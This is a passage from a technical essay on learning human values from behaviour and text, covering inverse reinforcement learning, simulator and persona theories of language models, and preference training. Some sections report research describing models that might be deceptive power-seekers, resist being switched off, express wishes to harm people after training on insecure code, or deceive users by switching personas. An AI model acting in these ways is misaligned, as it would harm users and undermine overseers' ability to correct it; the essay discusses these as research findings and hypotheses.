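| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Fixed habit: makes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three pairs predict the same thing every morning. Watching her in other kitchens doesn't help, since each pair extends to those as well. This is a deeper problem than the ambiguity of token-level rewards, which remains even when the observer knows the planner. It also leaves a cautious robot with no safe course, because whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

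Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start. A perfect predictor of everything a writer would write would therefore only satisfy that assumption, and their problem would remain unsolved.

The usual way to exclude explanations that look silly, like the anti-rational one, is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's whole policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits her generates that policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The fixed-habit explanation needs only the policy program and a brief instruction to ignore rewards, so its length is close to the minimum. This holds even if the million-bit program represents her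 goals, because the fixed-habit planner can contain the same program.

A preference for simpler explanations also can't separate a reward function from its opposite. Adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward, turns any explanation into an anti-rational explanation of the same behavior.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the size of each of her biases. For example, people offer more for goods just after thinking about a high number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses a fixed habit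 in half of all situations and a reward tailored to her choices in the rest.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two scientific theories make identical predictions, we can use either one. With preferences, the choice between explanations matters because the robot has to act on one of them, and that determines whether the woman gets tea or coffee.

### Was Kasparov trying to lose?

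Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper that posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. Armstrong reports Russell's example in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and won by mistake.

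Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous to say Kasparov was trying to lose, but describes playing chess against a young daughter and trying to lose without making it obvious. Sometimes Armstrong won anyway because she didn't see the trick available to her. A player's result therefore doesn't always show what the player wanted. We know Kasparov wanted to win because the match was public, with $700,000 at stake, and we know how much people value that amount of money. A machine would have to be given or learn that knowledge, including why people value real money differently from Monopoly money when both are coloured paper.

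Armstrong and Mindermann call such background judgements normative assumptions. They concern how a person's behaviour relates to her values, and her behaviour can't confirm them. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong imagines three sales of chocolate that differ in one detail: an irrelevant number, an attitude, or the taste. The pattern of behaviour is the same in each sale, with people paying more for one batch than for another. But Armstrong considers the effect of the number a bias, that of the attitude debatable, and that of the taste a plain preference.

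Russell is right that people rarely have to worry about anti-rational chess players. But the theorem applies to human observers too, so if they agree about Kasparov, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from his moves. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls human behaviour the "ultimate source of information" about human preferences, but it can't be the only source.

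Some hard cases involve only plausible hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a big pot, and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the one hand that beats hers. In both cases she acts sensibly on her beliefs, but the results she wants are opposite. *Poker example* adds that questioning her wouldn't show which explanation is true. If she hoped to flatter Bob, she would be unlikely to admit it.

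### How wrong can the model of a person be?

In practice, researchers hope that a roughly correct planner will lead to roughly correct values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is true. If we only need the inferred reward to identify the best courses of action, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. That excludes a smoker who wants to stop but usually lights up.

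The Boltzmann model can have the wrong temperature and still yield a reward that ranks all courses of action correctly, but any other error can make the ranking wrong. A robot would need the full ranking whenever the best course was unavailable and it had to choose among the others. If the model assumes that people always act optimally, any error in the model can make the ranking wrong.

A nearly correct discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards than immediate ones, does not guarantee nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two years after writing that they expected the results to be nearly correct. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.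 At a distance of 0.5, one reward function is practically no guide to the other, because almost all pairs are about that far apart.

Let $f_\gamma$ be a model of behaviour with discount rate $\gamma$, in which moving reward from one step to another, adjusted for discounting, leaves behaviour unchanged. The optimal and Boltzmann models both have this property. Suppose a person behaves according to $f_{\gamma_2}$, but the observer assumes $f_{\gamma_1}$. By the theorem, if $\gamma_1 \neq \gamma_2$ and actions affect what happens next at all, then for every $\varepsilon < 0.5$ the observer is not guaranteed to infer a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. This holds however close the two rates are, and whichever rate we use to measure the distance between rewards.

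An example with numbers shows how this happens. A woman can have a treat worth 1, or do a chore worth 0 that leads to a payoff of 2 one step later. Her discount rate is 0.9, so the chore is worth 1.8 to her and she usually does it. A robot assumes a rate of 0.91. Keeping the treat at 1, it looks for a reward $x$ for the chore and $y$ for the payoff that explain her behaviour:

$$x + 0.91\,y = 1.8$$

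The solution $x = -0.02$, $y = 2$ is almost exactly right, but $x = -180.2$, $y = 200$ fits just as well. At her real discount rate, the second solution makes the chore worth −0.2, so a robot that used it to advise her would recommend the treat.

This is a worst case. Few people would find a payoff of 200 and a chore of −180.2 plausible, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures. But the restriction would be another assumption, and the true reward would have to be among those it allows. In their 2024 review, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them. So it's worth improving the model of a person, even though no one can prove that a small remaining error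 is harmless.

A second theorem in the 2024 paper gives the same result for any error about the effects of actions. In text, the immediate effect of writing a word is certain, but writers usually care about what readers will do, and nobody can specify that exactly.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites a finding by Chan and colleagues that structured irrationality, when modelled correctly, can reveal more about rewards than perfectly rational behaviour does. Someone who never errs shows only which option is best, not how the others compare. Similarly, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that the behaviour of an agent still learning to act well generally reveals only which action it prefers in each state. The paper also observes that the Boltzmann model is an odd description of limited minds, because a person would have to know the value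 of every option exactly to make mistakes in the right proportions.

Beliefs raise the same difficulty as mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a method by Gong and Zhang that infers a person's reward function together with their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. Such methods need an assumption about how people act on their beliefs, and some biases cannot be detected from behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. For example, a diner might remember half of all bad meals as good ones. She chooses between two restaurants whose meals are good 20% and 60% of the time, but she remembers them as good 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased diner whose restaurants really are that good will always have the same probability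 of making each choice as she does, if both start with the same expectations and learn in the same way. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which diner is biased.

Biechy and colleagues found a way around this for confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the surer they are that an option is good. The observer secretly makes the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased person who was already confident in it stays with it. Whether an observer could detect the bias without intervening is an open question. An observer cannot intervene in a collection of texts that have already been written.

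### Is there a reward function to find?

Charlie Steiner, in *Humans aren't agents*, argues that humans have no true reward function behind their behaviour, which is what the observer has so far been trying to find. He compares them to a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever its sensor is too cold. We can describe the thermostat as wanting the house to be warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, it does nothing about it, so it then seems to want only the ground floor to be warm. As we extend the description to cover more situations, it eventually becomes an account of voltages that doesn't mention wants.

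Steiner thinks people are similar. In our ancestors' environment, Steiner would have acted like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. In a modern shop, Steiner is better described as wanting tasty things, such as Doritos. After a heroin injection, a description of Steiner's anatomy and chemistry would best predict Steiner's behavior. Steiner sees no reason to treat any one of these levels of description as the one that contains a person's true values.

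Several replies under the post disagree with this. One is that describing people by what they want is useful, since it lets us predict that Kasparov will beat a random opponent even though we can't predict his moves. Another is that people, unlike thermostats, can examine their own desires. Steiner accepts that people want things in the ordinary sense, but doubts that introspection, which is good at producing words, can produce a score for every state of the world.

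The objection works against a single reward function that applies in every situation, but it doesn't show that all descriptions of a person's wants are equally good. Few people would count an injected craving for heroin among Steiner's values. A richer description might also do better than a list of scores. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people's values generate other values, so an observer can infer some values from others. A father who wants his toddler to be safe will want a stair gate once he sees her climbing, even if he has never chosen one.

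Steiner concludes that a machine will have to learn from humans how they model humans. Text is unusually well suited to this task.

### What more text adds

More text doesn't weaken the theorem, because writing is behaviour too. Suppose a smoker writes every January that she wishes she could stop. She may want to stop but lack the willpower. She may enjoy smoking and write what her friends approve of. Or she may write the posts out of habit, just as she smokes out of habit. The posts are part of the policy we are trying to explain, and each interpretation of her smoking has a matching interpretation of the posts. To count her regret as evidence that she wants to stop, we have to assume that people usually mean what they write.

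But text also records how people interpret each other. *Humans interpreting humans*, another of Armstrong's posts, notes how similar these interpretations are. Most people agree that someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. A network that predicts novels, advice columns and court reports has to predict many such judgements. Armstrong therefore proposed that language models could supply the missing normative assumptions.

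To test this, Armstrong gave two short stories to GPT-3, an OpenAI model first released in 2020. In one, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moved his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. When asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, and mentioned his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. In the other, he made the same move against his young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess". GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be definite, but he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than winning.

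The answers are sensible, but the test was easy. The second story revealed Kasparov's aim, and the first resembled a famous match that the training data must have covered many times. Neither story mentioned who won, so GPT-3 was not tested on Russell's actual case. A commenter got the same results from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, but the original base model gave a wide range of creative but unhelpful answers. The base model may well have contained the relevant knowledge, but post-training seems to have made it give one sensible judgement when asked.

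Another commenter suggested using the model in the opposite direction, to predict actions from goals. The model would estimate how likely someone who wants to win is to play queen to d3, and how likely someone who wants to lose is to play it. Bayes' rule would then give the probable goal. This might be more reliable, because people describe what others did more fully than why they did it. But it amounts to learning the planner from text, so the planner would still reflect the assumptions of the writers who decided which characters wanted to win.

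A good predictor can therefore supply detailed judgements about motives and mistakes, far more than anyone could write down. Researchers would still have to assume that these judgements are the right ones to act on. That assumption is much shorter than a catalogue of human biases, but no amount of text can confirm it. The predictor learns the judgements because they help to predict words. Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* between interpreting people to predict them and interpreting them to find out what they want.

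This standard comes from people who write about other people's motives, and they can share the same mistakes. If most writers describe a depressed man as lazy, a predictor will learn that he prefers to stay in bed. Writers also disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, and other research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A predictor can interpret a defendant's behaviour as a prosecutor would or as a defence lawyer would, so whoever writes the prompt has some control over which standard applies. The developer also has some control through post-training. The commenter who compared the two versions of GPT-3 pointed out that OpenAI could have collected feedback from different people working to different specifications.

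## Does a model that only predicts text make decisions or hold values?

A base model may well complete "I'd love a cup of" with "tea". If a person said this, we would learn something about what they want, but it's less clear that we learn anything about what the model wants. In *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, a short forum discussion, one participant argues that a language model plainly has a utility function (a score for outcomes that it tries to raise) because it wants the most likely next token. Another replies that this score is only the training signal. The way these models are trained settles much of the disagreement.

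### Training on finished text

Suppose the training text is a detective story that ends "it was the butler who did it". After "it was the", the network gives "gardener" a probability of 0.7 and "butler" 0.1, so its loss on that word is high. Next it has to predict what follows "it was the butler", because the training program supplies the real text at every step, whatever the network predicted before. A prediction therefore affects the score for one token and has no effect on which tokens come later. Training minimises the usual next-token loss, written here with $w$ for the network's weights:

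$$L(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}} \left[ \sum_t \log P_w(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) \right]$$

The weights appear inside the logarithm, but they play no part in which texts turn up. Reinforcement learning instead maximises

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_w} \left[ R(y) \right]$$

where the weights do determine which texts turn up, so the network can earn a higher score by writing something different.

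The two-letter language shows how much this matters. After an $a$, the next letter is another $a$ 80% of the time, while after a $b$, it is equally likely to be $a$ or $b$. Texts that start with $a$ are therefore easier to predict, and a predictor that preferred easy texts would favor them. The table compares the average loss per text of an honest predictor, which gives each opening letter a probability of 0.5, and a steering predictor, which gives $a$ a probability of 0.9 and is otherwise the same.

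| | Loss on the existing texts | Loss on its own texts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest predictor | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Steering predictor | 1.80 | 0.84 |

Steering raises the loss on the existing texts, because half of them still start with $b$. It would lower the loss only if the engineers measured the loss on text the predictor itself wrote.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that an agent that valued correct prediction would write predictable text to make its later predictions easier, try to get better at predicting, and resist being switched off. The essay argues that next-token training gives no reason to expect any of this, since nobody samples text from the network during training and scores the consequences. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a predictor myopic if it makes each prediction as good as possible and never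 makes one worse to make later ones easier. A myopic predictor can still look ahead in the sense of the soft value, since its scores reflect how texts tend to continue, but it gains nothing by changing how they continue.

Once the network is writing, its outputs do have consequences. If it samples "gardener", the rest of the story is about a gardener, and if the text goes to a person or a software tool, it can have effects well beyond the story. But by then the outputs are no longer being scored. A participant in the forum discussion points out that a deployed model's weights are frozen, so its score on the training objective can no longer affect its behaviour.

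This argument doesn't prove that the network has no goals. Training selects for good predictions, and many internal processes could produce them. Hubinger and colleagues list several candidates, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. They warn that if all we know is that a model learned to predict, it could do anything in unfamiliar situations. They think a plain predictor is relatively likely because prediction is a simple objective, but this is a judgement about how training works, and they haven't proved it. The argument also covers only pre-training. Current assistants and agents also go through reinforcement learning, which, unlike pre-training, samples from the network and scores the results.

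### Many writers, one network

If the network has no goals, we still have to explain why its text so often reads as though someone with goals wrote it. *Simulators* compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a murderer does, but we don't attribute the murderer's goals to them. Similarly, one network (the simulator) can continue the text of any number of characters (the simulacra), and the goals belong to the characters rather than the network. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a predictor can simulate agents that pursue any goals, well or badly. Much of the text it predicts, such as the year in a timestamp, isn't an agent's action.

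The best evidence for this view is that a base model easily changes sides. It will write a politician's speech and then the opponent's rebuttal, or give a villain a brilliant plan and then the careless mistake that ruins it. Cao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a single reward function can always be found for such behaviour, but it would be a poor summary because it would mostly restate the model's probabilities.

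*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related point with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot in the same role doesn't settle on an object. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that fit. If we stopped after ten questions and generated the rest of the game several times, the object might be a teapot in one run, a mug in another and a watering can in a third. The paper suggests that the model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

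This is awkward for value learning, which assumes that the preference was there before the choice. An observer who inferred the chatbot's favourite object from one run would be describing that run. (Many current systems write private notes before they answer, and a model that first writes "teapot" in its notes can commit to it much as a person does.)

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a good predictor could model only the writer. What people write depends on what is going on around them, so the network also needs some model of the world. They compare the collection of training data to a camera. The network learns what the camera tends to record. A prompt is what the camera has recorded so far, and the network uses it to infer what kind of situation would have produced those words.

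In one of their examples, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, ARC being a research organisation, it wrote a report announcing a full solution. GPT-3.5 was post-trained, so it is an imperfect example of a model that only predicts text. Still, neither answer shows what the model thinks about alignment, because the added words made a different kind of document more likely.

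On this view, a prompt can be dangerous even if the network has no goals. Suppose we prompt a model with the opening of some research far better than anything humans have produced. The model estimates that 99.9% of possible authors are human and 0.1% are AI systems, and that a human would write something this good one time in a million and an AI system one time in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, there is then about a 91% probability that the author is an AI system. The model would write what that system would write, and nobody has checked that system's goals. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise conditioning the model to predict humans.

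Stuart Russell draws a more worrying conclusion from the same kind of training. People write to sell things, win arguments and find partners, so a network that learns to imitate them may acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself. This would repeat, on a much larger scale, the mistake of the robot that learns to fetch coffee for itself.

There is some reason to say that a model that predicts text makes decisions and has goals. A network that predicts a chess master's moves must in some way work out good moves, and when it generates a game, those same computations choose the moves. But a record of a chess game contains both players' moves, so if the network had taken on the players' goals, its goal would have to switch between a win for White and a win for Black on every move. It makes more sense to attribute each goal to the player than to the network.

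That reply works less well for goals that nearly all writers share, such as being believed and staying alive. If a network's characters pursue these goals in nearly every context, an observer couldn't easily tell whether the goals belong to the characters or to the network. For some purposes the difference wouldn't matter. *Simulators* cites another writer's remark that the consequences of a model's actions can be as deadly as those of an agent's, even if the model doesn't care about them.

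### Selecting a persona

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah extend the simulator view to the assistants that people use. They say that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is sensible to discuss the Assistant's goals and values, as we would those of a character in a novel, but riskier to attribute goals or values to the network itself.

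This account can explain some odd results. Networks trained to write insecure code sometimes start to express a wish to harm people. A person who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more plausible. The effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then only weak evidence about the writer's character. Post-trained networks also behave like base models when prompted outside the usual chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and completed the file.

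Another of their tests fits less well. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and, depending on the result, assign either a dice problem or a plan to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with the side that assigned the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. A pure predictor should give each side about 50%, and across 50 versions of the message, the base model typically did. So post-training produced the bias, which appeared in the user's words rather than the Assistant's.

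Marks and colleagues set out several explanations. In the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the network itself has preferences and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine, and some of the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. The router view falls between these: post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching personas. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would truthfully deny knowing about them, but the system as a whole would deceive the user.

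Marks and colleagues say they are unsure which of these views is right, and that their observations don't settle it. In the router case, someone who knew everything about Alice's and Bob's values still couldn't predict what the system does.

### If the same words had different effects

The argument about simulators relies on analogies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test, defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

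Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square on each side of it. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is 90% likely to be on the right. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time, so the mouse goes right. If someone makes the cheese 90% likely to be on the left instead, a mouse that knows this will go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe won't grow if somebody widens the pipe, even if it was exactly the right size to stop the water before.

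The weather fails this test, which is encouraging, because a reward function fits the weather as well as it fits a language model.

We can apply the test to a base model by connecting it to a kitchen machine that makes tea when the model writes "tea" and coffee when it writes "coffee", then swapping the wires so that each word produces the other drink. A person who wanted tea would soon learn to ask for coffee. The frozen model still computes the same probabilities for the same prompt, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

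If the prompt says that the machine's buttons are mislabelled, as in "The labels on the machine are the wrong way round. Maria wants tea, so she presses the button marked", a capable base model will probably continue with "coffee". Its output then does adapt to the effects of the action. But if the prompt said that Maria wanted coffee, the model would probably continue with "tea". The adaptation serves Maria's goal, which was supplied by whoever wrote the prompt.

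Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Similarly, a frozen policy from reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent by their definition, but the policy together with its training process is, because retraining it in a setting where its actions had different effects would produce a different policy.

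If we crossed the wires and retrained the base model on the same texts, we would get the same model, because next-token training doesn't depend on what the model's words do in the kitchen. Changing how predictions are scored would change the model. If the engineers rewarded unlikely tokens, for example, training would produce a network that favoured them. So the training process and the network together qualify as an agent, whose actions are predictions and whose utility is the log-probability of the real text. The forum participant who said that a language model wants the likeliest token was nearly right about this larger system, but not about the network that people use.

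*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' test assumes that some variables represent utilities, and that it is theoretical rather than practical. The test also requires separate variables for the mechanisms behind events, such as the rule that determines where the cheese goes. But the theory doesn't define what counts as a mechanism, and the test can find an agent in a situation when the analyst includes these variables and none when the analyst leaves them out. The kitchen example has a similar weakness, since the answer depends on whether we count the prompt as part of the system.

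### Two doors

A decision-maker also has to distinguish its own actions from evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that a good predictor can fail to do this. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

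The model predicts the expert perfectly well. Before the expert moves, it gives each door a probability of 0.5. After the expert opens the left door, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It samples from its own predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin, and opens the left door. In every record it has learned from, the opened door had the prize, so it is again certain of a prize. The calculation behind this is

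$$P(\text{prize on left} \mid \text{left door opened}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open the left door if the prize were on the left and if it were on the right. They don't apply here, because the model picked without knowing where the prize was. Its chance of opening the left door was 0.5 in either case, so the correct calculation is

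$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

In causal inference terms, the model should treat its own choice as an intervention, not an observation. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for the error of treating it as an observation. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) had already built the intervention rule into a design for adaptive agents.

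The error can persist even after the imitator sees the results of its actions. In another of their examples, a player chooses among five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator with no information tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Machine 3 had a 20% chance of being the best, and after this loss the chance should fall to 8%. An imitator that counts its own pick as the expert's will raise it to 33%. Ortega and colleagues ran three simulations of 20 rounds each. In two of them, this deluded imitator settled on a bad machine, and in one of those it played that machine 19 times and won 5 times. When the imitator treated its picks as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs.

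Language models can make the same error because their own words are added to the context alongside everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. The mathematics model that made up a program's output of 0.0 and continued from it may have made a similar error, since people who write down a program's output have usually run the program.

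A model is sometimes right to treat its own words as evidence. Ortega and colleagues note that if the pick came before the prize and determined where it went, the pick would reveal where the prize was. Similarly, when a novelist writes that the butler committed the murder, that becomes true in the story. A base model that treats all its text this way can write fiction reasonably well but is unreliable when it reports facts.

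The error is small when the context already reveals what the expert knew. When it is large, more text of the same kind won't fix it. Ortega and colleagues instead propose letting the model act during training and having an expert show what they would have done at each point. A fixed collection of old text can't supply these responses without some assumptions about what the experts knew, because its writers never responded to the model's mistakes.

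### Letting a predictor advise

Another option is to let the model only forecast, and to have a separate rule choose the action. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, worked out when this is safe. In their setting, a model predicts the next state of the world, such as a price movement or an opponent's move, and the decision-maker picks an action $a_t$ before seeing the actual state $x_t$. They measure regret, the average amount by which the best single action would have beaten the actions taken:

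$$\text{Regret} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ U(a, x_t) - U(a_t, x_t) \right]$$

Here $U$ is the decision-maker's utility, and $T$ is the number of rounds.

If the states come from the distribution the model has learned, always taking the best action for its forecast gives an expected regret of zero or less. This can fail if an opponent who knows the model chooses the states. Suppose the decision-maker must guess a bit, 0 or 1, and the opponent always plays the bit that the decision-maker is about to reject. The decision-maker is wrong every time, but always guessing the more common bit would have been right in at least half the rounds, so the regret is at least 0.5.

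Some randomness helps, and Mohri and colleagues add it by using the Boltzmann choice model with a low temperature. But the forecasts must also respond to what happens. A model that always gives 1 a probability of one third makes the decision-maker guess 0 nearly every time, even against an opponent who has only played 1. A much simpler model, which gives each state a probability roughly proportional to how often it has come up so far, keeps regret close to zero over a long game against any opponent.

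Mohri and colleagues prove that any predictor can be given this protection. Their method follows the original model until its regret grows unusually large, then switches to the counting model. This barely changes the predictions on ordinary data, because the switch almost never happens there.

The proof requires a model that can use the whole history. Some predictors that use only a fixed number of recent tokens can't be protected without substantially changing their predictions or giving them a longer context. In experiments with very small networks and sequences of 1,024 bits, the protected network had vanishing regret on all eight kinds of sequence tested and did as well as the original on the sequences the original had learned.

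Two predictors can therefore have almost the same next-token loss even though one gives safe advice against an opponent and the other gives disastrous advice, so good prediction alone doesn't make a good decision-maker. The values in this setting are also all in $U$, which the decision-maker supplies, so the same forecast of rising prices could be used by a pension fund or by someone trying to bankrupt it.

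### Knowing values and acting on them

A predictor could supply a description of $U$. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made this part of the problem look much easier than many people expected. He said GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person. He reasoned that if ordinary training produces this ability as a by-product, human values can't be as hard to specify as earlier writers on AI risk had suggested.

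Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the researchers whose earlier work was at issue, replied that understanding was never supposed to be the hard part. He had written in the abstract of a paper on value learning that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act as they intended. It is easy to know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The hard part, according to Soares, is to pick out a goal that would still be good if a very powerful system pursued it as far as possible. Such a system would find outcomes that seem good to the people judging them but aren't, so agreement with human verdicts on familiar cases is weak evidence that a goal meets this standard.

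Barnett and Soares disagreed less than this suggests. Barnett said the argument had always been about whether a system could state values in a form that people could check and use, not whether it could understand them, and conceded that GPT-4 still fell somewhat short of ordinary people at this. Soares didn't dispute that GPT-4 was nearly as good as ordinary people at such judgements, but denied that ordinary people could directly name something safe to optimise. Soares allowed that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing a system at whatever they would endorse after more thought. Soares thought that if this worked, value learning would not be especially hard, and most of the difficulty would lie in getting a system to pursue any chosen target at all.

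Barnett's argument is strongest as a claim about information, since a base model has learned a great deal about what people approve of. But the prompt still determines whether the model predicts the judgment of a very good person or a dishonest one.

Barnett and Soares still disagreed about whose judgement a powerful system should follow. Barnett expected near-term models to lose almost all their remaining flaws. Soares thought that a system following a model's picture of human judgement would probably do much worse than one following careful people, because subtle errors in the model's picture of how people reflect on hard questions would grow into large differences in the system's final goals. The next-token loss can't reveal such errors, because it measures only how well the model predicts what people have already written.

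## What changes when the predictor is trained on human preferences?

Preference training adds people's judgments of text that a model has written. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the one she thinks is better. If the prompt asks for three causes of World War I, one response might list three causes while the other continues the prompt as a homework website might, and she will presumably pick the list. This is ordinary choice data, in which the rater is the chooser, the two responses are the option set, and her pick is the record. Nobody has to guess what else she could have picked, which was a large part of the problem with treating a restaurant review as a choice. The usual choice model for this data is Bradley-Terry.

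*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) treats preference training as fitting the kind of choice model that economists fit to shoppers. The prompt is the setting of the choice, and the responses are the products on offer. Two responses are the smallest possible set of options, but a rater could also pick the best of several or rank her favourite few. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, an early assistant, but split them into pairs for training. Tang and Feng's method trains on the whole ranking, and it did better than pairwise methods on three small assistant models.

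The raters' picks still need interpreting. Developers usually pay raters to judge text that other people will read, and they write the guidelines the raters follow, so the picks partly reflect the developers' idea of a good answer. Raters also disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two studies in which raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. A single reward function fitted to all the raters can misdescribe each of them, as the reward of zero for writing "God willing" does.

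### Reward with a penalty

The standard method fits a reward model to the picks, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well. If that were the whole objective, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Someone who used the same prompt to ask for a poem every morning would get the same poem each time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward function captured human preferences perfectly.

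Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a given prompt, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the new model's probability of response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of the same response, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.

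The best model has a simple formula. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

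The objective is now $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Training can't change $Z$, so the best model is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

This is the Boltzmann choice model with each response weighted by its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ acts as the temperature. The formula behind triviality bias is the special case where the reward is the reference model's log-probability.

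### The predictor as a prior

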